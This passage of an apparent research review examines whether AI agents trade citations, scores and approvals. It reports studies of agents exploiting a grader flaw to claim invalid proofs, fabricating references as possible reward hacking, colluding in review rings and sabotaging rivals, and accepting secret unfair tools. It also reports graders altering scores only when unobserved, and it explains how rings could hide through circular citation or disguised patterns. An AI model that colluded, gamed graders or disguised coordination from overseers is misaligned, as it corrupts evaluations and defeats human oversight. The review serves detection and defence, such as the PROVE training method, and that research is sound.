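This is much more direct evidence of shared taste than the general observations about AI judges' blind spots. But a taste shared by every agent does not by itself produce more mutual citation than chance would. Suppose 100 agents have each written one paper. A third of the papers suit the common taste, and every agent cites each of those with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2, for an average of one third. The probability that B cites A depends only on A's paper, not on whether A cites B. About a third of citations are therefore returned, as chance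 predicts. The papers that suit the common taste collect more citations, but no citation rings form.

Now suppose the agents belong to two model families of equal size. Each agent cites papers by its own family with probability $1/2$ and papers by the other with probability $1/6$. The average is again about one third, but the share of citations returned is

$$\frac{(1/2)^2 + (1/6)^2}{1/2 + 1/6} \approx 0.42.$$

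By the measure used for physicists and for votes, this is an excess reciprocity of about $(0.42-0.33)/(1-0.33) \approx 0.13$, even though nobody has traded anything. Explaining mutual citation by taste therefore requires showing that agents prefer the work of their own kind, not just that they agree about which papers are good.

In a second experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, eight models repeated the task over twelve rounds, and each round's 120 new papers joined the pool. By the end, each model was apparently choosing mostly among papers it had written itself. It cited these 27% to 34% of the times they appeared, about the rate expected by chance. The citation rate for the original human papers rose from 33% to an average of 63% as they became rarer.

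The models evidently did not strongly prefer their own writing to human writing, although the human papers may also have been better. The experiment does not compare a model's own papers with those of other models, the comparison the two-family example requires. It also could not show models exchanging citations, because each call to a model was separate and being cited brought no benefit.

### References to papers that do not exist

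When given real papers, the models in that study rarely invented references. The highest average rate for any model in the first experiment was 1.2% per prompt. Models that have to produce references from memory invent them much more often. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether training encourages models to invent references, and registered his predictions before querying any model.

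The study used 900 questions on American case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi compared twelve versions of openly available models. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text. Others had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer.

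Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%. When asked for citations, post-trained models fabricated far more, while the original three base models fabricated somewhat less. The gap between these changes was 47.8 percentage points. The gap fell to 41.5 points when Naboulsi added three more models, including a base model that fabricated more when asked for citations. Asking for citations also had a larger effect than asking for an equally long answer, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the registered one.

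This looks like reward hacking, since evaluators often don't check whether a cited work exists. To test whether a careless evaluator would encourage the habit, Naboulsi trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The model scored post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, largely because they contained more citations.

But another registered prediction failed, because post-training did not increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate should have been strongest. The models may also have been following instructions to provide references. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

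Fabrication is a different problem from mutual citation. An invented reference has no real author who could cite the agent in return, so the agent gains only from readers who count references without checking them. A reader can expose the invention by looking up the reference. That check doesn't catch a reference exchanged between two agents, because the paper is real, so the reader has to judge whether the citation was warranted.

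The two problems could still reinforce each other. If training teaches models to supply long reference lists, an agent can add a partner's paper without leaving out a better one. In the payoff model, that lowers $c$, what an agent loses by giving an undeserved citation.

### Archives, peer scores and funding

*AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a preprint server for research agents. One automated laboratory uploads its findings, and another searches for and builds on them. Unlike in CiteAgent, citations do not make a paper easier to find, because the server ranks papers by similarity to the query. The server apparently offers no reward for citations and was not used to measure reciprocity.

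Reputation has a larger role in ASCollab, a system built to look for findings in cancer data (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez et al., 2025, *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*). Sixteen GPT-4o agents with different specialisms worked for 40 rounds, each writing a report every round, either alone or with advice from collaborators it invited. Agents could search an archive of accepted reports and a registry that listed each agent's expertise, accepted papers and citations.

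Two other agents reviewed each report without seeing the author's name and scored its support, soundness, significance and originality from 1 to 4. A separate agent then compared related reports in groups of four, and the top half of each round's reports entered the archive. When an accepted report cited an earlier one, the system added the citation to the earlier author's public record.

Peer scores determined which reports other agents could find, and citations improved an author's visible reputation. Neither changed the agents' weights or earned them money. The agents were asked for novel and well-supported findings, so they had no stated reason to seek citations for their own sake.

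The acceptance rule would also discourage general leniency if agents cared about acceptance. Only half of the reports could be accepted, so a generous score for one report reduced the chances of the others, possibly including the reviewer's own. As with rankings, a small ring could gain from generous reviews, but the whole community could not. Anonymous reviewing would make it harder for a ring to trade favors, though 16 agents with known specialisms might often be able to guess who wrote a report.

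A human expert's ratings suggest that the scores were not simply inflated. The expert rated the 25 top-scoring reports from ASCollab and 25 from agents working without the archive or collaborators, and found ASCollab's more novel and better. The reports that ASCollab had scored highest also got the expert's highest ratings.

Agents sometimes had good reasons to build on each other's work. In one case, an agent extended a colleague's finding about two genes into a broader hypothesis about cell death in kidney cancer, part of which human researchers later published independently. Citing the colleague would be deserved in that case, even if the colleague later cited the agent back. Liu and colleagues show that some pairs collaborated repeatedly, but they do not report whether agents cited each other back more often than chance would predict.

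*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to simulating an economy of credit. Its simulation, SUTO, combines citation, peer review, funding and career survival, and the full study covers over 40,000 simulated researchers in 61 runs. Each agent chooses a real paper that matches its research direction, submits it as its own work instead of writing one, and selects earlier papers to cite.

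Three agents review each submission, and every conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, choosing those with the highest scores. Agents in industry receive money for accepted papers. Those at universities apply for grants from funders that consider their proposals and their record of accepted and rejected papers. Research costs money, and an agent that runs out has to leave. In the three largest runs, the population fell from 5,000 to about 2,530 in ten years.

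Good reviews therefore help the agent that receives them get funding. Citations do not seem to, since the funders' criteria do not mention them. The reviewer gains nothing from a generous score, and reviews are normally anonymous, so an author doesn't know which reviewer to favour in return. Jin and colleagues also analysed self-citation, but their main findings do not cover whether agents cite those who cite them.

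Jin and colleagues checked for favouritism in reviews. Showing reviewers the first author's invented name and institution raised scores by 0.055 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.077 points in a follow-up with 120 papers. Telling reviewers how they were connected to the author, such as through shared collaborators, made little further difference. The reviewers had nothing to gain from favouritism, and under those conditions they seem to have responded slightly to identity but hardly at all to personal ties.

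Funding became much more unequal during the simulation, with the Gini coefficient rising from about 0.04 to 0.36. Yet agents that had narrowly won an early grant had no detectable funding advantage over the next three years. Citation inequality was high from the start and stayed at around 0.55. Unequal credit is therefore weak evidence of either a citation ring or a lasting advantage from early success.

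No published experiment appears to have paid agents for citations from their peers. SUTO would be a good place to try it, with two runs that differ only in whether funders see citation counts. Mutual citation could increase even if no agent learned to return citations, because agents that already tended to do so might survive longer and become a larger share of the population.

### When invalid proofs spread through a shared library

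In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which describes 100 agents that were supposed to prove mathematical conjectures together. Clark, in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web, in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, report on the paper. The agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and were instructed not to cheat. They had 71 conjectures to work on, some of them still open problems. They could post on a bulletin board, send private messages and read a shared library, where the system placed every proof that passed an automatic grader.

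After about an hour, the agents had solved 37 problems with valid proofs. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let invalid proofs pass. Its submissions went into the library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found them and worked out how to exploit the flaw. Within 27 minutes, the group had used it to get passing grades on all 34 remaining problems.

Nine agents exploited the flaw without hesitation. Another five refused at first and then joined in. According to Clark, some of these five concluded from the accepted proofs that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others had watched cheaters take problems that they themselves were working on honestly. Each problem went permanently to the first agent that submitted an accepted proof, so an honest agent could lose the credit for a problem while still working on its proof.

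This was the spread of a shortcut rather than an exchange of credit. An agent that copied the shortcut gave nothing to the agent that discovered it, and competed with it, because every problem the copier claimed was one fewer for the discoverer. Each agent could benefit alone and needed only the shortcut from the others.

Passing a check still gave the library's contents more authority than they deserved, as approval from a careless reviewer might. Agents could learn from an accepted proof that a method worked, even if no agent had praised it. Inflated endorsements in a research archive could spread bad methods in the same way, even if the endorsing agents didn't intend it.

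Another 24 agents objected without being asked to police the group. One audited the library, privately warned three others that they had been "swindled", and stopped proving theorems in protest. A second confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board, and filed a bug report. A third demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. The remaining 62 agents never noticed the cheating.

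The objections did not stop the exploit. Nobody was reading the complaints during the run, and agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. DeepMind's researchers argue that repairing graders will not be enough, because exploiters can search for new flaws quickly and persistently. They recommend rules that agents help make and penalties that increase with repeated violations, following Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. The library spread the exploit but also let honest agents discover it, so closing the library would have removed their main source of evidence.

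More agents objected than cheated, which is encouraging, but the same may not hold for mutual citation. The cheaters were taking problems away from honest agents, which gave those agents a reason to complain. Members of a citation ring benefit from each other's favours, so they have no such reason. Complaints would have to come from outsiders who lose citations or rank, and they may not notice the loss.

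Outsiders would also find it harder to prove that a citation was a favour. An agent can test whether a proof exploits a flaw, as one of the objectors did, but there is no comparable test for citations. If agents had the power to remove each other's work, one might also falsely accuse a rival to claim its credit. Some of the objectors may have acted as they did because they thought they might be watched. One guessed that the problems were there to test whether agents would cheat.

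## Alliances and secret coordination

DeepMind's agents spread their shortcut without instructions to help each other, but in most experiments on alliances between agents, the researchers set up part of the alliance. They may tell agents who their allies are, open a private channel between two of them, or offer a secret advantage and let the agents decide whether to take it. An experiment shows more clearly what agents would do on their own when the researchers set up less of the alliance.

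### Rings of declared allies

*When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li et al., 2026) simulated a conference where language models were both authors and reviewers. Each simulation had 50 agents in one research field and ran for ten rounds. Four agents reviewed each paper, and the conference accepted the 27% with the highest average scores, so every paper an agent reviewed competed with its own. Ten of the agents were split into two rings of five, which their prompts described as informal alliances. All the agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in some simulations and on Qwen3.7-Flash in others.

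The software gave reviewers an honest score for each paper, so they did not judge the papers themselves. They could report that score, lower a rival's score by two levels or, if they belonged to a ring, give an ally the top score. Any dishonest report carried a 1% chance of an audit and a two-round suspension. Because reviewers knew the honest score, an inflated score in this game can't be a mistake or a matter of taste.

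Ring members gave allies the top score 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the condition. They could hardly have learned this from being rewarded, because an agent had no way to find out which allies had favoured it in return. Each decision was a separate call to the model, and the prompt listed the allies' new papers but not the scores those allies had given the agent's own work. Members also favoured allies about 95% of the time when their stated goal was only to get their own papers accepted, although the top score then helped a competitor. They may have hoped for something in return, but telling them that they were allies seems to have been enough to make them give the top score.

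Members also marked down outsiders' papers, which Li and colleagues call sabotage. This makes sense if members want to maximise the whole ring's acceptances, because pushing a good paper below the cutoff frees a place for a rejected one. Suppose 50 rejected papers are equally likely to get that place, and each agent wrote two of them. A reviewer that counts only its own papers gains $2/50 = 0.04$ acceptances on average. A member that counts the papers of all five allies gains $10/50 = 0.20$, at the same risk of an audit.

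To find out how much of the sabotage came from this incentive, Li and colleagues changed the members' goal to their own acceptances and left the rings in place. The table shows how often reviewers lowered a rival's score when they had the chance. The last row shows the results for a program that maximises its expected payoff.

| Reviewer | Ring members' goal | Ring members | Other reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
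| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Ring's acceptances | 75% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Own acceptances | 39% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Ring's acceptances | 30% | 13% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | Own acceptances | 26% | 15% |
| Payoff-maximising program | Own acceptances | 14% | 17% |

With the individual goal, 44% of the gap between ring members and other reviewers remained for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen, although the payoffs predict no gap. Li and colleagues attribute the remainder to in-group bias, which other researchers have also found in language models. The wording may have contributed, since all reviewers read about rivals but only ring members read about rivals and allies together. The experiment did not try other terms. Members may also have kept counting their allies' papers despite the new goal.

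Sabotage makes endorsement inflation harder to measure. If ring members raise their allies' scores by one point and lower outsiders' scores by two, the three-point gap could be mistaken for inflation alone, even though two of those points come from lowering outsiders' scores. Researchers need an independent estimate of each paper's quality to separate the two effects.

In further simulations, DeepSeek agents chose their own allies each round. They accepted about a fifth of proposals and had about two allies each. On average, they gave these allies the top score 77% to 86% of the time, less often than in the assigned rings. They chose partners with average acceptance records, while the payoff-maximising program preferred agents with fewer acceptances. There is little sign that the DeepSeek agents had worked out which alliances would benefit them most.

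### Talking about collusion and acting on it

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents collude when they can but have not been told to. The agents shared a cooperative task, such as dividing software jobs among engineers with different skills. They discussed their plans, and then each committed to a choice. The researchers knew the value of every combination of choices in advance, so they could compare the outcome with the best possible one.

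Let $F_n$ be the score the team is supposed to maximise and $x^*$ the best set of choices. If a coalition $S$ chooses $\tilde x_S$ while the other agents' choices stay at $\bar x_{-S}$, the coalition is collusive by at least $\Delta$ when

$$F_n(x^*) - F_n(\tilde x_S, \bar x_{-S}) \ge \Delta.$$

The left side is the team's regret. If the best plan is worth 100 points and the team gets 90, the regret is 10. Clumsy agents would also cause regret, so a second measure, coalition advantage, shows who bore the loss by comparing how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice. If outsiders could have gained 4 points each on average and coalition members 1, the advantage is 3. A language model also reads the messages and rates the signs of collusion from 0 to 5.

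Measures based on what agents say can disagree with measures based on what they do or gain. Nakamura and colleagues call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then make ordinary choices. A coalition may fail to carry out its plan because its members coordinate badly or control too little. In a hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments. Poor coordination seems to explain the failures of a coalition running on Kimi-K2, since letting its members choose first brought no significant gain even though better options were open to them. A coalition can also gain through tacit coordination or luck, without its members saying anything suspicious.

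The main experiment covered 19 models. In one condition, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel, with no hint that they should collude and nothing to distinguish it from the public channel. In another, their prompt also included an instruction to maximise their joint reward. The table compares both conditions with teams that had only the public channel.

| Change from teams without a private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
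|---|---|---|
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The abstract concludes that most models tend to collude when they have a private channel, but the evidence for this is weak. If the channel made no difference to the agents' gains, about half of the models would still show a rise by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. In a more informative test, reported in an appendix, the private channel raised the average collusion rating by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It also raised coalition advantage by 0.31, but that interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on advantage. The channel changed how agents talked, but most models gained only when given an instruction.

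Even the change in talk may be partly harmless. In one private-channel message that Nakamura and colleagues quote, an agent says which task it wants and suggests that the pair avoid duplicating work. The channel also gave the two agents more room to talk, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of secrecy. GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception, since its coalitions gained an average of 2.18 points from the channel alone across 50 pairs of runs. The researchers treat this result as exploratory because they chose the model for the follow-up after it had already shown a large effect.

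Another experiment tested whether coalitions could win over outsiders by presenting a self-serving choice as a favour and asking for one in return. The tactic reduced the coalition's average regret in three of nine combinations of model and communication network and increased it in the other six. Each average came from only five runs.

### Offering agents an unfair advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let agents decide whether to have a secret alliance in two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and claim they match a target card, and the next player can challenge the claim. In Cleanup, players collect apples but must also clean a river so that more apples grow, and they can temporarily freeze each other.

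One agent was offered a tool, either a private channel or secret strategic hints. If it accepted, it chose a partner, who also had to agree. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players, and refusing carried no penalty. Ten of the 12 models accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused.

Zeng and Rudzicz then varied the offer. Each cell gives the acceptance rate for the private channel, followed by the rate for the hints.

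| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral description | Ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 81%, 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100%, 98% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 58%, 90% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 100%, 49% | 0%, 0% |

The two models that had refused the tools often accepted them when the offer no longer described them as unfair. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. An agent told only about a private channel has less reason to think that using it would be wrong, which makes these results slightly less damning. But Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools only 0% to 37% of the time under similar neutral wording, so they were not accepting every tool they were offered.

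Another control removed the instruction to maximise survival and points. All eight open-weight models responded as before, but GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14% and DeepSeek-R1's from 100% to 24%. For some models, then, much of the apparent willingness to collude came from being told to win. When the private channel no longer came from the game's designer, GPT-4.1 accepted it 52% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B never did, but most of the other models that had accepted it still did so nearly every time.

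Four small open-weight models also kept playing with the tools. In Liar's Bar, the challenge rate of agents with a private channel fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Nearly three quarters of their 1,869 private messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. Not challenging a partner's claims is much like approving its work without checking. The secret hints explicitly recommended sparing a partner, but agents with only the private channel arranged this themselves. However, they had accepted a channel described as an unfair advantage, which is a strong clue about how to use it. The games involved no training, so the experiment concerns what agents choose when offered an alliance.

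### Coordination that nobody requested

The clearest cases of coordination without instructions come from simulated markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model sellers that valued future profits came to charge 22% above the competitive price. The excess was 36% with three such sellers but only 3% with five. Giving the two sellers different information reduced their excess to 7%. Sellers can respond to their rivals' prices without exchanging messages, much as agents can respond to citations. If these results carry over, citation exchanges should be easier to sustain in small groups whose members all see the same record.

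An experiment on citations could borrow the design of *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), another pricing study. Its agents can't communicate, and they are prompted to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination or rivals' strategies. Their only memory is a table of the last 20 periods and two short notes, one with a plan for the next period and one on what they have learned. If citations replaced prices, any trading of citations would have to come from the agents' experience or from habits they already had, and a comparison group without the reward could separate the two.

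Agents have also coordinated outside such experiments without being told to. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently on a hacking test found each other on a secret message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scorer worked, so this was not an exchange of citations.

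Agents may inflate each other's scores without expecting a return. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model it evaluated would act to protect another model, though nobody had assigned that goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that, in some cases, a model grading its peers pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching and altered the scores when it thought they were not. This is concealed endorsement inflation, but nothing suggests that the grader was trading favours.

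### Does a ring need to hide?

Research on secret collusion started from a different worry, that agents might exchange messages their overseers could not recognise. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) defined collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. It is secret when the agents communicate through hidden channels that look innocent. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues later reported in *Hidden in Plain Text* that optimisation pressure can indirectly produce such communication, so agents might learn it without being told to.

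Motwani and colleagues also explain when agents benefit from hiding collusion. If collusion helps agents reach their goal equally well whether or not they hide it, but they lose something when an overseer catches them, they do better by hiding it. If nobody penalises open collusion, hiding it brings no advantage and may take some effort.

Citation exchange often falls into the second case. The cited agent benefits directly and can see who cited it, so it can cite that agent in return without a message or an agreement. In the payoff model, the exchange can last if the two agents are likely enough to meet again. With the same numbers, an opening citation is worth trying if the chance of getting one back is only slightly above 10%.

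Human reviewers find it much harder than language-model agents to trade favours. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, studied strangers who recruit each other on public platforms to bid for each other's papers and return high scores. Whoever first reveals a submission gives the other person evidence to report. Bids are private, so if a partner isn't assigned the paper, the author can't tell whether they bid for it. Even a partner who is assigned it gains nothing by inflating the score if the two never deal with each other again. The arrangement survives because authors see the reviews of their own papers, deadlines recur every few months and the group remembers who reciprocated. A public citation record gives agents the same visibility, repeated dealings and memory of who reciprocated, without their having to post a recruitment message.

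Colluding reviewers also depend on being assigned each other's papers. In the simulated conference with rings of five, random assignment gave a member's paper about a 30% chance of reaching at least one ally. With 10,000 reviewers, the chance was only 0.77% even for a ring of 20. Li and colleagues found that such a ring got 0.243% of its papers accepted through collusion, but 71.0% when the conference granted 30% of the allies' requests to review each other. An agent choosing references can cite any paper it finds without such permission.

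Upvotes are harder to trade on a site that shows only the totals, as Moltbook's public interface does. An agent there can see that its post gained a vote but not who cast it, so the voter would have to identify itself, perhaps in a comment, to get something in return. It could do this openly, since nothing stops an agent from thanking another for its support.

Hiding a citation ring becomes useful once someone looks for rings and penalises them. In the payoff model, an expected penalty of 0.9 per undeserved citation ends every exchange, but a penalty of 0.2 does not. Agents that hid well enough to lower the expected penalty from 0.9 to 0.2 could profit again if hiding reduced their payoff by less than 0.7 per citation and they were likely enough to meet again.

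They could do this by making the pattern of citations look ordinary, without hidden messages. Xing and Brian tested the equivalent tactic for paper bids in a simulated conference. Their colluders mixed dishonest bids with genuine ones, spread them around a larger ring and manipulated the software that matches reviewers to papers. The best detector achieved an F1 score of 0.322. This measure combines the share of colluders found with the share of accusations that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. If the two shares were equal, each would be about one third. The colluders displaced 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers barely changed, so published averages would not have revealed the collusion.

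A citation ring would be harder to detect if its members cited in a circle. If A cites B, B cites C and C cites A, everyone gives and receives one citation, but no pair cites each other, so a test for excess reciprocity finds nothing. Without an agreement, a circle is harder to sustain than mutual citation. If C stops citing A, A can't withhold a citation from C because it never gave one. It can only stop citing B and hope that B then stops citing C. The members would probably need to agree on a plan, and they would have a reason to hide it if their overseers read and punish such agreements. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that penalising agents in training for openly discussing collusion encourages them to coordinate tacitly or through hidden messages instead.

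There is little evidence so far that language-model agents disguise exchanges of endorsements. The graders that behaved well only when they thought they were being watched suggest that some models could do so. But the GPT-6-Luna agents in Cahyono's game were honest with the auditor even when this hurt their partners.

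## Rewarding the evidence behind an approval

Rings are hard to detect, and punishing the ones that overseers detect gives the others a reason to hide. Developers can instead change which endorsements they reward. If agents earn points for agreeing with other reviewers, they can score well by praising whatever the others praise. If they earn points when the work turns out to be correct, they can score well by guessing, as they did in the peer-verification game. Developers could also give points only for endorsements that rest on evidence the agent has received. Luo and colleagues built their training method, PROVE, around this idea after working out why a simpler remedy fails.

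### Why a fixed penalty fails

The simpler remedy keeps the points for correct verdicts and adds a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose an acceptance earns 1 point if the work is correct and loses $1+\lambda$ points if it is not, where $\lambda$ is the added penalty. A rejection loses 1 point if the work is correct and earns 1 if it is not. A reviewer with no evidence, whose partner is right with probability $p$, can then expect

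$$E[\text{accept}] = p - (1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad E[\text{reject}] = (1-p) - p.$$

Accepting pays more whenever $2p > (1-p)(2+\lambda)$. To deter it, the penalty must therefore exceed

$$\lambda^* = \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

Qwen3.6-27B solved about 87% of its tasks, which puts the threshold at $1.48/0.13$, or about 11. The threshold rises steeply as partners become more reliable.

| Chance that the partner is right | Penalty needed |
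|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

Bad work becomes rarer as $p$ rises, so the penalty for each mistaken acceptance has to increase to outweigh the growing number that are correct by luck. A penalty that works for today's agents may therefore be too small when better ones replace them.

Setting a very large penalty from the start would instead make reviewers reject work they have good reason to accept. A reviewer with some evidence should accept only if its confidence exceeds $(2+\lambda)/(4+\lambda)$, which is 99% when $\lambda = 196$. At that penalty, a reviewer that had read the whole log and was 95% sure of the work would have to reject it.

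Even a well-chosen penalty makes training noisy. With $p = 0.87$ and $\lambda = 12$, rejecting beats accepting by only 0.08 points on average, but each acceptance either earns 1 point or loses 13. A model would need many examples to learn which was better. Luo and colleagues add that $p$ differs between tasks and models and shifts during training, so the right penalty changes too.

Designers of blockchains, where computers check one another's calculations, faced the same problem earlier. *It Takes Two* (2024) calls it the Verifier's Dilemma. If everyone submits honest work, checking finds nothing, so verifiers can save effort by skipping it, but then submitters can cheat. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), which describes a system called TrueBit, notes that a reward for finding errors motivates verifiers only if they expect errors. TrueBit therefore sometimes forces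 participants to submit wrong answers and pays them for doing so.

Planted errors lower $p$. To bring it from 0.87 to 0.75, where a penalty of 4 is enough, an overseer would have to replace about 14% of submissions with faulty ones. This would spoil a lot of work, and the overseer would have to keep adjusting the share as agents improved.

A penalty for accepting without evidence avoids the threshold because it applies whether the work is good or bad. Cahyono tried one on pairs of agents that already accepted each other's work, and most kept accepting it. PROVE applies the same principle through training, before agents form the habit.

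### How PROVE assigns rewards

In PROVE, agents play the peer-verification game with its original points and feedback, so an agent that rejects correct work still reads that it was wrong to do so. PROVE changes only the reward used to update the agents' weights.

The software first checks whether the partner's log arrived. It removes the spaces, cuts the log into pieces of 50 characters, and looks for each piece in the partner's messages. The log counts as received if at least 99% of the pieces appear there exactly. The verdict then earns one of these rewards:

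| Evidence | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| Log not received | −1 | 0 |

Whether the work is correct affects the reward only if the reviewer had the log. Without the log, accepting earns one point less than rejecting, however reliable the partner is. With the log, a reviewer that judges correctly with probability $a$ can expect $2a-1$ points, which is more than the 0 for rejecting without the log if $a > 1/2$. The reward therefore doesn't give agents a reason to reject everything when they can check.

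A game consists of hundreds of model calls, of which only one per agent in each episode is a verdict. Under ordinary group-relative policy optimization, every call would receive the game's total reward. An agent that accepted once without evidence would score higher than one that did so twice, so the update would reinforce its bad acceptance along with its other calls.

PROVE instead gives each call the reward for the result it influences. A verdict gets its own reward from the table, and a private reflection gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, so an agent benefits from sending its log even if the log leads its partner to reject its work. The update compares each call with the same call in other attempts at the same tasks. If the agent accepts in every attempt, the comparison gives no signal, so learning presumably starts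 in the early episodes, where attempts still differ.

Luo and colleagues separately rewarded the calls in which an agent does its own task, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They did this because the same weights do the work and review it, and training only the reviewing could make the agent worse at its tasks.

### What the training changed

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each, in 12 updates. They adjusted only a small set of added weights. They then tested the model in ten-episode games on ten task sequences it had not seen.

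With the narrow channel, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% before training to 1.0% after. The improvement lasted beyond the length of the training games. From the seventh episode on, the rate was 2.5%, compared with 97.5% before training. Across games with the narrow channel and games with room for the log, agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks after training, compared with 87.0% before. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so a modest decline is still possible.

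Trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong, and more often than before because they rejected more. After such feedback, untrained agents wrote a reflection relaxing the rule in 78% of cases, and when they did, they accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time. Trained agents wrote such a reflection in 32% of cases, and then accepted without the log 9% of the time. Across all rejections marked as wrong, the share followed by an acceptance without the log fell from 58% to 4%.

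A shorter comparison supports giving separate credit for the agent's own task. Luo and colleagues trained versions with and without this credit for four updates, then tested them in six-episode games.

| Model | Both accept without the log | Own tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3% | 85.8% |
| Trained with task credit | 8.3% | 86.7% |
| Trained without task credit | 25.0% | 80.8% |

They did not report the version without task credit after all 12 updates, so it might have caught up with more training.

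The trained agent also rarely accepted without the log when paired with an untrained agent, doing so in 8.5% of its verdicts. Its partner did so in 69.0%, almost as often as when paired with another untrained agent. One trained reviewer is therefore enough to stop mutual acceptance in a pair, but it does not make its partner stricter.

The share of faulty work that reviewers rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%, but most of the increase came from the narrow channel, where the log never arrived and the trained agents rejected nearly everything. The published percentages imply that they rejected 25 of 26 faulty pieces there, along with 164 of 174 correct ones, so their verdicts were almost useless for telling faulty work from correct work. The verdicts are still an improvement for an operator, who no longer mistakes unchecked work for checked work.

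When the channel had room for the log, the trained agents rejected 13 of 28 faulty pieces, compared with 8 of 26 before training. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. The figures also imply that the trained agents accepted seven faulty pieces after receiving the complete log. The untrained agents had accepted eleven. The check shows that the evidence reached the reviewer, but not that the reviewer read it carefully or could spot the mistake.

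The check can also be too strict. A reviewer has no original to compare a log with, so it can't tell whether its partner's copy is exact. Of the trained agents' acceptances that counted as lacking the log in these games, 36.4% came after a complete log in a slightly different format, and another 27.3% came after at least 90% of one. PROVE penalises these acceptances even though the reviewer may have had all the evidence it needed. When Luo and colleagues compared only letters and digits, the trained agents' rate of acceptance without the log fell from 33.0% to 21.0%.

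These results come from one game played in pairs. The trained model also did well when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit, with both agents accepting in at most 1.7% of episodes. However, the rule itself stayed the same. Each test game began with empty memories, so the results don't show whether the training would break a habit already recorded in a pair's memories.

### What the same rule would require of a citation

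PROVE could in principle work for other decisions, given a rule about what evidence a decision requires and a check, outside the agents' control, that the evidence arrived. Luo and colleagues suggest, for example, approving code only after its tests pass. They do not discuss citations, but the rule is easy to adapt to them.

In the archive of agents A, B and C, suppose B loses 1 point for citing a paper it has never opened. If B has opened the paper, B earns 1 point for citing it when the paper supports B's claim and loses 1 point when it does not. B earns nothing for leaving the paper out. When B's own work depends on the cited result, B earns the point only if someone has also reproduced that result.

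Rewarding evidence separately has helped agents that search for information before answering. According to *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026), training for correct answers alone made such an agent more accurate, but on one test the share of its correct answers with supporting evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. Giving separate credit for finding evidence and for answering raised that share from 76.9% to 93.4% in the main comparison and also improved accuracy. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that three agents trained for correct answers cited unused sources about as often as the model they started from. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one citation in seven was to an unused source.

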